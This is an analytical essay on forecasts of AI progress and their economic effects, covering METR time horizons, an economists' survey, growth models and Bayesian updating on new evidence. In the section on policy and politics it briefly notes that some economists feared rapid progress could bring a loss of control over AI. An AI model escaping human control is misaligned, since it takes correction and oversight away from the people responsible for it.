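Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations themselves. From the companies' own data, he calculates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Benchmark extrapolations give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster, which could explain a large part of the gap but not all of it. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its benchmark scores, a 33-fold gap would delay the milestones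 by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam finds that performance on real work has been improving more slowly, in which case the delay grows over time.

### Why the results exceed the survey figures

Much of the difference between these forecasts and the economists' 14% arises because they are about different events. Suppose an economist accepts Halstead's 60% for an automated coder by January 2030 and thinks there is an 85% chance that nobody seriously slows AI development. If both happen, she gives a 50% chance that science and office work will have advanced nearly as far by the end of 2030. If they have, she gives a 60% chance that robots will be good enough for the panel to choose "rapid". Multiplying the four gives 15%, close to the average economist's estimate for the rapid scenario, even though she accepts Halstead's forecast for coding.

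The November forecasts are harder to reconcile with 14%. AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would satisfy most of the rapid scenario apart from its robots. Someone who gives such AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 can hold the 14% estimate only if she thinks the rest has at most a 40% chance of following by the end of 2030. For someone who gives it a 65% chance, the limit is 22%. Both calculations ignore the possibility that such AI first arrives between 2028 and 2030. These forecasts differ from the typical economist's about AI itself, though the economists answered months before METR's report and may have changed their views since.

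The AI Futures model includes little about robots, because horizons, coding uplift and software companies' revenue don't measure physical work. To partly compensate, Lifland shortens the period after the automated coder because AI might also speed up hardware research and manufacturing, and Halstead limits how long that period can last in his simulations. These adjustments could be right, but they rest on unaided judgment, as survey answers do.

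Models also give higher figures because they include only the delays their authors thought of, while a survey respondent can leave room for others without naming them. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. Lifland chose 2030 to allow for such unnamed delays, and in August 2026 he still thought his date looked more accurate. Three months later, the group concluded that its newer model had predicted progress that was too slow. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has almost no resolved forecasts to check such models against, and they recommend that independent groups test the influential ones.

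An economist who distrusts the November dates can still use the model to decide what evidence would change her mind. If better-documented measurements at several companies showed that AI speeds up research by a factor of about 1.2, most of the reason for moving the dates into 2027 would disappear. If they confirmed a factor of 1.7, she would have to explain why research that is already this much faster won't bring the other milestones forward too.

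## Why economists expect capable AI but ordinary growth

Even an economist who accepts the earliest dates for automated coding may forecast ordinary economic growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61%. Yet their median forecast for annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) is 2.5% for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with an average of 2.4% for 2021–2025.

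### What economists expect in each scenario

The table gives the economists' median forecasts, first conditional on each scenario and then unconditional. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The participation rate is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Measure | Recent value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All possibilities |
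|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP growth a year, to 2030 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Labour productivity growth a year, to 2030 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
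| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

The growth forecasts are roughly consistent with each other. Weighting each scenario's growth by its average probability gives 0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%. The rapid scenario has little effect on this average because it is unlikely and its growth is only 1.3 percentage points higher than in the slow scenario. If economists had expected 10% growth in the rapid scenario, the average would be 3.4%.

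The fit is rough because the sum works for averages, but the survey asked for 50th percentiles. Suppose an economist gives a 14% chance to a world with 30% growth and otherwise expects growth of about 2.3%. Her average forecast is over 6%, but if she is about as uncertain as her colleagues about growth without an explosion, her 50th percentile is only about 2.6%. So the 2.5% figure alone doesn't show that economists rule out explosive growth.

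The forecasts for the rapid scenario are better evidence. In that scenario, the median economist's 90th percentile for growth is 5.5% for 2025–2029 and 7% for 2045–2049. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile for 2045–2049 at 10% or more, so they see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10% in that period if progress is rapid.

Even the 2.5% growth forecast is high compared with most others. Karger and colleagues compare it with nine official and private forecasts for the same years, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is higher. The other eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The rapid scenario's 3.5% would be unusual today, since the last ten-year period with faster growth ended in 2001. By 2050, that growth would make the economy about 25% larger than it would be under the unconditional forecast.

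The dates of the forecast matter too. The first growth period ends in 2029, a year before the panel judges which scenario came true, and it includes 2025, which was nearly over when the survey began. If growth was 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.9% over the next three years for the five-year average to reach 3.3%.

The employment forecasts are more dramatic. The economists expect a participation rate of 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid. The rate was last below 60% for a full year in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in that scenario. The forecasts imply that participation will fall from 62% in February 2026 by 7 points if progress is rapid and by 2.8 if it is slow. They attribute the 2.8 points to ageing and other trends, and the remaining 4.2 to AI. With 270 million adults, 4.2 points is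 about 11 million people, which they round down. Most of these people would not count as unemployed, because they would have stopped looking for work.

The economists' medians for output, productivity and participation are harder to reconcile. GDP growth roughly equals growth in output per hour plus growth in the workforce. Before any population growth, falling participation shrinks the workforce by about 1.1% a year in the rapid scenario and 0.4% in the slow one. Labour productivity grows 1.2 points faster in the rapid scenario, so GDP should grow only about half a point faster, but the medians differ by 1.3 points. The medians may come from different people, but the mismatch suggests that many respondents considered each question separately, which is a reason not to treat the 3.3% as a precise prediction.

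### Why rapid AI adds so little

Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify the reasons in respondents' written explanations, then checked the results by hand. For growth, they describe how common the reasons were without giving percentages. The reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. These economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. For example, a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until she rearranged the factory to take advantage of it.

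Even if AI can outdo people at most work by the end of 2030, economists expect it to assist with only about a quarter of working hours, 16 percentage points more than in the slow scenario. If AI made those additional hours 30% more productive, output per hour would be about 5% higher by 2030, or about one point of extra growth a year over five years. This is close to the 1.2-point difference between their annual productivity growth forecasts for the two scenarios.

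Some economists added that early gains may not show up in the statistics. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff and redesign procedures, and national accounts mostly don't count this work as investment. The firm seems to use more labour and capital for the same output, so measured productivity stays low at first and rises later. Data centres can also raise output per worker without raising total factor productivity (TFP), because they give each worker more capital.

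Energy and chips also limit growth, because power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An AI system can count towards the rapid scenario because it is cheaper than a professional, even if there are too few chips to run it in every office.

Economists also cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and political instability. These are good reasons to forecast slow growth, but most would apply in every scenario. They may help explain why economists forecast only 2% growth if AI progress is slow, but not why they expect rapid progress to add so little.

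Policy and politics matter more when they depend on the scenario. Governments might restrict AI more if it becomes very capable, and some respondents thought rapid progress could bring unrest, war or a loss of control over AI. One economist could imagine AI destroying most of human civilisation and growth falling to zero. The median for the rapid scenario therefore reflects both successful and disastrous outcomes. The economists' 10th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 is 1%, no higher than a pessimistic forecast would be today.

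The forecasts for the 2040s test the diffusion argument. If adoption takes a decade or two, much of the benefit of rapid progress by 2030 should have arrived by 2045–2049. AI experts' growth forecasts fit this pattern, rising from 3.7% in the earlier period to 5.3% in 2045–2049. Economists' forecasts hardly change, from 3.3% to 3.5%. Slow diffusion can explain the economists' forecast for the earlier period, but it can't by itself explain why their later forecast is still so low. They must expect more lasting limits or give great weight to history. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

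### Counting tasks

One way to calculate a lasting effect is to add up the savings task by task. The best-known sceptical estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, does this. In simplified form,

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

The shares weight each task by its cost to the economy, so a task that costs twice as much counts twice. Suppose AI can affect 20% of tasks, firms find it profitable to use AI for a quarter of those within ten years, and doing so cuts the total cost of that quarter by 14%. The gain is 0.2 × 0.25 × 14%, or 0.7% over the decade. These round numbers are illustrative, but they reproduce Acemoglu's result of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Multiplying three fractions gives a small estimate even when none of them seems especially pessimistic.

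According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu's main finding is that most tasks AI could affect have little value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both. The point about reliability is the most out of date, because METR's time horizons have lengthened many times over since 2024. The share of tasks worth automating has therefore probably grown, even if real work is messier than the tests.

The share of tasks AI can affect depends on the definition. A widely used measure counts a task as exposed if a language model can at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Many more tasks qualify if developers can build additional software around the model. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4 could do with such software, and their annual gains were 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times Acemoglu's. (Exposure doesn't seem to have guided the survey's economists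 much. When the researchers compared this measure with economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow, they found no relationship.)

The evidence on cost savings is less settled. A coding uplift of 1.2, METR's highest estimate, would save 17% of working time, while an uplift of 4, the Anthropic staff's average, would save 75%. Programmers are also among AI's heaviest users, so neither figure should be applied to the whole economy.

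Task counting doesn't predict explosive growth even with generous inputs. If AI affects 60% of tasks, half of those tasks are worth automating within ten years, and the average saving is 40%, the gain is 12%, or a little over one percentage point a year. The economists' TFP forecast is also one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Their answers resemble what task counting gives for very capable AI that firms adopt at an ordinary pace, whether or not they calculated it this way.

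Shifts in spending can also hold back overall growth. When AI makes some products cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on things it can't make cheaper, such as live care or haircuts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. OECD researchers included this effect in a model with several sectors and estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### When growth feeds on itself

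Counting tasks leaves out what people do with the extra output. In 2023 Philip Trammell, who also co-wrote the economists' survey, and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which how people use that output determines AI's effect on growth.

In an ordinary economy, machines need operators. A workshop with ten workers and ten machines gains little from buying ten more machines, because nobody is free to run them. If machines can run themselves, doubling their number doubles output, and the owner can spend the extra output on more machines. Suppose $100 of such machines produces $30 of output a year. If the owner reinvests half of that, using $5 to replace worn-out machines and $10 to add new ones, the stock of machines and its output both grow by 10% a year.

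That growth is fast but steady, and it would accelerate if AI also did the research that improves the machines. If better designs raise output from $30 to $60 per $100 of machines, the same rule gives 25% growth, which pays for more research. In models with both loops, growth can keep accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Karger and colleagues also cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI make this very uncertain.

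These models differ from Acemoglu's estimate on whether some necessary work remains that only people can do. Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, and each takes half of all working hours. If AI does one kind at almost no cost, everyone can move to the other, and output doubles. Output then stops rising because the remaining work still needs people. Spread over 20 years, the doubling adds 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. If AI does 90% of the work, output can rise tenfold, which adds about 12 points a year over the same period. If AI does all of it, the supply of workers no longer limits output.

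The last few tasks therefore have a large effect on growth, and many of them may be physical. The survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots, but respondents who departed from its wording most often imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Such a forecaster could accept every equation in the explosive growth models and still expect 4% growth. Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can often replace a costly service with a cheaper one, which would raise the ceilings in the example.

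### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares forecasts by the additional annual growth they imply. In the spring of 2023, for example, Goldman Sachs forecast an additional 1.5 percentage points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast 2.8. Cunningham concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about adoption, AI's current effects, or how well AI services can replace human ones.

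Karger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their survey. They illustrate their method in an appendix with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by these probabilities, their growth forecasts average 4.4% and 2.8%. If A adopted B's probability but kept her own views on growth, her forecast would fall to 2.6%, close to B's, so the two disagree mostly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

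The full method splits variance, the average squared distance of possible outcomes from their mean, into disagreement between forecasters and the uncertainty that each of them reports. In the imaginary example, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for 3%. For the real economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the figures are 0.3% and 16.1%. The remaining 84% is the economists' own uncertainty, so someone who knew which economist was right would still be quite unsure about growth.

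The 0.3% looks like near-agreement about AI, but the economists' probabilities for rapid progress differ widely. The share is small because of how the calculation works:

variance from disagreement about AI = variance of the probabilities × (growth gap)²

The growth gap is the difference in expected growth between the rapid scenario and the other two combined. The published results imply that it is about one percentage point. If A and B both expect growth of 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, their forecasts become 2.7% and 2.4%. They disagree about AI as much as before, but their growth forecasts now differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

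The gap is so small that disagreement about whether AI will progress rapidly could not have accounted for most of the variance. With an average probability of 14%, disagreement would be greatest if 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain it wouldn't happen. Even then, it would account for only about 5% of the variance. With the economists' actual probabilities, the gap would have to be about seven points for disagreement about AI progress to matter as much as disagreement about its effects. This assumes that the other parts of the variance stay the same, although economists would probably disagree more about the effects if they expected them to be larger.

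So the survey counts against Cunningham's claim as a description of these 69 economists. It is weaker evidence about the wider debate, which includes people who expect rapid AI to bring growth of 10% or 30%. In that debate, the main dispute could easily be how likely such AI is. Karger and colleagues observe that Acemoglu and the explosive-growth theorists largely agree on how the economy works but have different levels of AI capability and adoption in mind.

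The decomposition also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists differ most over which of those two is likelier, and the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress runs from 17% to 60%. But the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth. A rough calculation from these numbers suggests that separating the scenarios would move one or two of the 16.1 points from disagreement about effects to disagreement about AI, which wouldn't change the result.

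Each scenario bundles several abilities, which is harder to correct for. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may picture different AI under the same label, for example one with excellent robots and the other with poor ones. If their growth forecasts then differ, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small because respondents described broadly similar worlds in their explanations. But the last few tasks matter so much in the growth models that even a modest difference in the robots people imagine could be important.

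The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, which keeps a few extreme answers from determining the result. But the cap also reduces the gap between scenarios for anyone who expects explosive growth. It probably matters more for the AI experts than for the economists, few of whom expected growth anywhere near 10% by 2030.

The questionnaire may also have narrowed the gap. It displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. When a chart shows growth near 2% or 3% for decades, 4% looks bold, even for a scenario unlike anything in that period. Nobody has measured this effect. Among LEAP's computer scientists in February 2026, the median forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario was 5%, and a quarter gave 9.3% or more. For that quarter, the gap between scenarios is probably close to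 seven points, so the probability of rapid progress matters about as much to their growth forecasts as its effects do.

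## How a piece of evidence should change the probability

Economists expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than under slow or moderate progress. A strong growth figure would therefore be weak evidence of rapid progress, because growth could easily be that strong without it. Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much this or any other evidence should change the probability of rapid progress.

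### Bayes' rule

The economists' 14% is equivalent to rapid progress in 140 of 1,000 equally likely futures. Suppose some event, such as an AI system running a small company for a year, happens in half of the rapid futures and a quarter of the others. It then happens in 70 rapid futures and 215 others. Someone who sees the event is in one of those 285 futures, so her probability of rapid progress should rise from 14% to 70 out of 285, or about 25%.

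The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 14% chance is 14/86, or about 0.163. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if rapid progress is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. Here it is 50% divided by 25%, which is 2. The odds double to 0.326, which converts to a probability of 0.326/1.326, or 25% again.

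| Starting probability | Ratio of 1/2 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 14% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 62% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 71% |

A ratio of 10 is high for a single observation. If an event has a 50% chance of happening when rapid progress is coming, it must have only a 5% chance when it isn't. Surprise alone doesn't make an event strong evidence. An event with a 2% chance if rapid progress is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't would surprise everyone, but its ratio is only 2.

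The two surveys disagree by about as much as one fairly strong piece of evidence would move a forecast. Under the rule, moving from the 10% median in the economists' survey to the 20% median in LEAP takes a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

### The likelihoods inside a growth forecast

Conditional forecasts already imply some likelihoods. If an economist's 90th percentile for growth under rapid progress is 5.5%, she gives growth above 5.5% a 10% chance in that scenario. Her forecast for the other scenarios also implies a probability of growth above 5.5%, and dividing the first probability by the second gives her likelihood ratio.

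Calculating a likelihood ratio takes a range as well as a central estimate for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for cybercrime losses are $70 billion if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, but the medians alone don't give a ratio. If each forecast could easily be wrong by $50 billion, a loss of $70 billion would hardly distinguish the scenarios, but if each were accurate to within $5 billion, the same loss would leave little doubt that progress had been rapid.

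Karger and colleagues publish enough figures to do the calculation for growth in 2025–2029. The economists' pooled forecast for the rapid scenario is centred on 3.4%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.0 percentage points. For the slow and moderate scenarios combined, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, and the other published figures imply a centre of about 2.4%. The calculation below assumes that both pooled forecasts follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve. This is an approximation, because a pool of many people's bell curves is not exactly a bell curve.

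Leaving out a constant that cancels, the height of a normal curve at growth rate *g* is

height = exp(−(*g* − centre)² / (2 × SD²)) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation. The likelihood ratio is the height of the rapid curve divided by the height of the other one. At 3.5% growth the heights are 0.50 and 0.52, so the ratio is just under 1.

| Average growth, 2025–2029 | Likelihood ratio | 14% becomes |
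|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 0.6 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 0.95 | 13% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 32% |
| 7% | about 30 | 83% |

Five years of 3.5% growth would be the best in a generation and almost exactly what economists expect from rapid progress, but it would barely change the probability of rapid progress. Economists are so unsure what rapid progress would do that its curve is wide and low, even at its centre near 3.5%. The curve for growth without rapid progress has started to fall by that point, but its peak is higher, so the two curves are about equally high there. At 5%, the curve without rapid progress has fallen much further, and the probability of rapid progress rises to roughly a third.

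The last row is less reliable than the others because it depends on the far end of the curves. If the standard deviation for slow and moderate progress were 1.7 points instead of 1.4, the ratio at 7% would drop from about 30 to between 6 and 7. The formula also gives a ratio of about 2.5 in favour of rapid progress if the economy shrinks by 2% a year, because the rapid curve is wider on both sides. This result has some basis, since some economists feared that rapid progress could bring unrest or worse, but the shape of a bell curve is not enough reason to treat a depression as a sign of very capable AI.

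Pooling also affects the result, because the median economist's own ranges are narrower than the pooled curves. With those narrower ranges, the likelihood ratio at 3.5% growth is still close to 1, so growth at that rate should barely change the probability under either calculation. At 5% growth the ratio is about 10, enough to raise a 14% probability of rapid progress to around 60%. How much 5% growth should change the probability therefore depends on how confident someone is about growth without rapid AI.

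Waiting for this evidence isn't very practical, because the five-year average will only be available in early 2030. Single-year growth is available sooner but varies more with recessions and recoveries, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The economists' forecasts for AI's electricity use and AI-assisted working hours also provide likelihoods, and those outcomes differ more between the scenarios.

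### Four ways to get the ratio wrong

The most common error is probably to change a probability in response to news that was already expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with results. On FrontierMath, the best score had been 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. The median forecaster predicted 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Although this was a large gain, someone who had predicted 40% had no reason to change their view of 2030. There was more reason to update on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because the result beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points.

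An expected success and an unexpected failure can change a probability by very different amounts. Suppose AI has a 95% chance of passing a test by 2027 if rapid progress is coming and an 85% chance if it isn't. A pass, which is the kind of result people who follow AI tend to hear about, has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises a 14% probability of rapid progress to 15%. A failure has a ratio of 1/3 and lowers the same 14% to 5%.

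Betting markets on the weather show how little a well-informed forecaster reacts to an official announcement. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares prices on the exchange Kalshi with an official US forecast that is updated every hour. When the official forecast for Chicago changed by 1°F, the market's estimate moved by about 0.02°F in total, with no jump at the time of publication. The traders may have already known the news or thought most revisions were noise, and either would be a good reason not to react.

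Another error is to count one cause several times. Suppose that AI companies announce more spending, chip makers report more orders, and technology shares rise, and that each observation alone has a ratio of 2. Multiplying the three gives 8, which raises 14% to 57%. But the spending may have caused both the orders and the rise in share prices, and all three may reflect the same optimism among a few executives and investors. If, given the spending, the orders are only 1.1 times as likely with rapid progress as without it, and the rise in share prices only 1.05 times as likely, the combined ratio is 2.3 and the probability rises to 27%.

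People also mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The rapid scenario is hard to imagine without AI that can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, but the moderate scenario includes this ability too. If the ability is certain under rapid progress, 90% likely under moderate progress and 10% under slow progress, seeing it changes the economists' average probabilities as follows.

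| Scenario | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 6% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 70% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 23% |

Evidence against slow progress that doesn't help to distinguish rapid from moderate progress adds most to the moderate scenario, because that scenario had more probability to start with. Even if such evidence ruled out slow progress completely, it would raise the probability of rapid progress only to 14/61.4, or 23%. To go higher, a forecaster needs to see something that the moderate description leaves out, such as AI that shortens years of research to weeks, or robots that can fix the plumbing in a house they have never seen. Much of the news about AI helps more to rule out slow progress than to distinguish between the other two scenarios.

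The remaining error is to confuse evidence about what AI can do with evidence about its economic effects. A boom in data-centre construction raises GDP while the builders are at work, even if the AI that later runs there proves less capable than expected. Employment figures are also easy to misread. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found similar falls but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted generative AI. An economist would have to show that AI caused such a fall before treating it as a sign of capable AI. Even if it did, AI that can replace only junior staff fits the moderate scenario at least as well as the rapid one.

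The confusion works in the other direction too. Suppose extraordinary test results persuade an economist to raise her probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%. With the pooled centres of 3.4% and 2.4%, her expected growth rate rises by less than 0.4 percentage points, so a large change in her view of AI barely changes her growth forecast. Ordinary growth in 2027 would also be a poor reason to dismiss the test results, since most firms would not yet have had time to use the new systems.

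### What a quiet year should do

Whether a period without news should lower the probability depends on how a forecaster thinks rapid progress would arrive.

Rapid progress could come from a sudden breakthrough that is equally likely in any year. A 14% chance over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is then about 3% a year. If 2026 passes without a breakthrough, four years remain and the probability falls to 11%. If the following years also pass without one, it falls to 9%, then 6%, then 3% at the start of 2030. A forecaster who reasons this way but still says 14% in 2029 in effect now thinks a breakthrough is much more likely in each remaining year, and she should be able to explain why.

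If progress is steady and some measure of ability has to grow 32-fold in five years, it has to double every year. By the end of 2027 it should have grown fourfold, which still leaves AI far short of the target. The absence of rapid AI at that point has a ratio of 1, because nobody who assumes steady progress expected it by then. The probability should change with whether the measure has doubled each year. If a doubling in a given year is 80% likely in futures that reach the target and 40% likely in the rest, each doubling has a ratio of 2 and each failure to double has a ratio of 1/3.

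Most people presumably think rapid progress could come from either a breakthrough or a continuing trend. If half of the 14% comes from breakthroughs and half from a trend that can't produce rapid progress before 2030, a year with no breakthrough and no news about the trend lowers the total only to about 13%. The economists gave a single figure for the end of 2030, so there is no way to tell how much it should fall after each year without news.

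On the breakthrough view, a forecaster can know that her estimate will probably fall and still have no reason to lower it now. If she starts the year at 14%, she has a 97% chance of ending it at 11% and a 3% chance of ending it at 100%, which average to 14%. So neither a long run of small downward revisions nor a single large jump upwards shows that someone was too slow to react.

### Asking people for their updates in advance

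Researchers can ask forecasters how they would respond to evidence that does not exist yet. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in an August 2025 pilot study with 10 superforecasters and 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting.

Participants estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. They then estimated it again under several hypothetical test results.

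| Condition | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio these medians imply | about 1.0 | about 2.5 |

METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but nearly all of that comes from the superforecasters changing their estimates. The experts may have already expected the result, or they may have thought it had little to do with a threefold acceleration. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right. A single superforecaster could consistently go from 8% to 18% only if she gave the result at most a 44% chance, since 44% of 18% already accounts for her original 8%.

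Participants expected to learn little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, partly because many already anticipated it. One also doubted that the benchmark captured novelty and open-ended planning, and another thought that developers would end up training to the test, even unintentionally. Participants disagreed more about a third hypothetical result, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Given that result, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

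Participants also forecast four extreme events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. For example, doubling 18% and 0.5% gives 36% and 1%. The two groups could therefore see the same acceleration and still disagree widely about its consequences.

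With 18 participants, replacing one or two people could move a median a long way, and on several questions individual answers differed by orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they don't represent AI specialists in general. The two groups may also have pictured different things, since experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI while the superforecasters were split on that. The pilot is more useful as an example of how to ask such questions than as a source of likelihood ratios.

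### How forecasters revise when the news is real

Records of how forecasters actually revised their estimates are a useful check on answers like these. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled ones tended to make rare, large revisions or to restate their earlier forecasts.

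Forecasters who revised often also knew more about the subject and consulted more information, so frequent revision could simply be a habit of knowledgeable people. An experiment described in Scientific American partly addresses this. Researchers gave about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training. The trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and forecast more accurately than the control group. The training may have improved accuracy in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't prove that small steps were the cause.

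If most news has a likelihood ratio close to 1, Bayes' rule would change the probability in small steps. These steps can add up, since ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.1 each would raise a probability of 14% to 30%.

A large update is sometimes justified, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains one in unusual detail. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts it at about 20 times, and thinks well over 100 times is plausible. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be a good deal faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. This second update is legitimate if the faster progress results from the new ability and he doesn't later treat it as separate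 confirmation. Otherwise, he would be counting the same evidence twice. Because he recorded what he had expected, readers can judge how large the surprise was.

Evidence can also make forecasters more confident in an estimate without changing it much. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines only slightly after a lot of new modelling, but became somewhat more confident in them. A forecaster who based a 14% estimate on many sources should usually change it less in response to the next headline than one who picked 14% because it sounded reasonable.

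Researchers can also study revision in AI forecasting systems, because they can record the systems' estimates at every stage. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks two systems as they research questions. It scores them by the squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25. On 229 questions, one system improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded estimates, with little change in the final quarter of its research. Both systems became more confident on all three sets of questions, but the paper reports gains for the second system on only two of them, so more reading can apparently make a forecaster more confident without making it more accurate.

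Scoring a forecast against the outcome doesn't show whether each revision was the right size. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) therefore uses the changing forecasts of human crowds as its standard, on the grounds that they are a reasonable guide to how much the news should change a forecast. That seems fair for questions on which crowds have a good record. But forecasters have repeatedly guessed too low on AI benchmarks, so a system that copied the crowd's revisions there might also copy its mistakes.

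## Evidence from chips, data centres and electricity

AI's electricity use should distinguish the three scenarios much better than economic growth does. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects AI to use 2.3% of US electricity in 2030 if progress is slow, 4.9% if it is moderate and 7.4% if it is rapid. Some of the evidence is already visible, because companies have to order chips and start buildings years before they use them, although nobody will know the true share until after the panel has chosen a scenario.

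### From spending to capability

To turn money into AI capability, a company buys chips, houses them in a building with enough electricity and cooling, and uses them for training, which produces new models, or for inference, which runs existing ones. Inference can also raise capability. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computing power before they answer produces particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science.

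| Step | Usual time | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Too few processors, too little memory or packaging |
| Build a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Permits, cooling equipment, finance, a late grid connection |
| Build a large power plant | 2–3 years | Permits, turbines |
| Expand an existing chip factory | About 2 years | Late delivery of chip-making machines |
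| Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | The same, plus permits and construction |
| Train a leading model | Up to about 9 months | Technical failures, too little data, a deliberate pause |

Most of these times come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The two-year figure for a gigawatt site comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as of 5 November 2026. Some data centres are built faster. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

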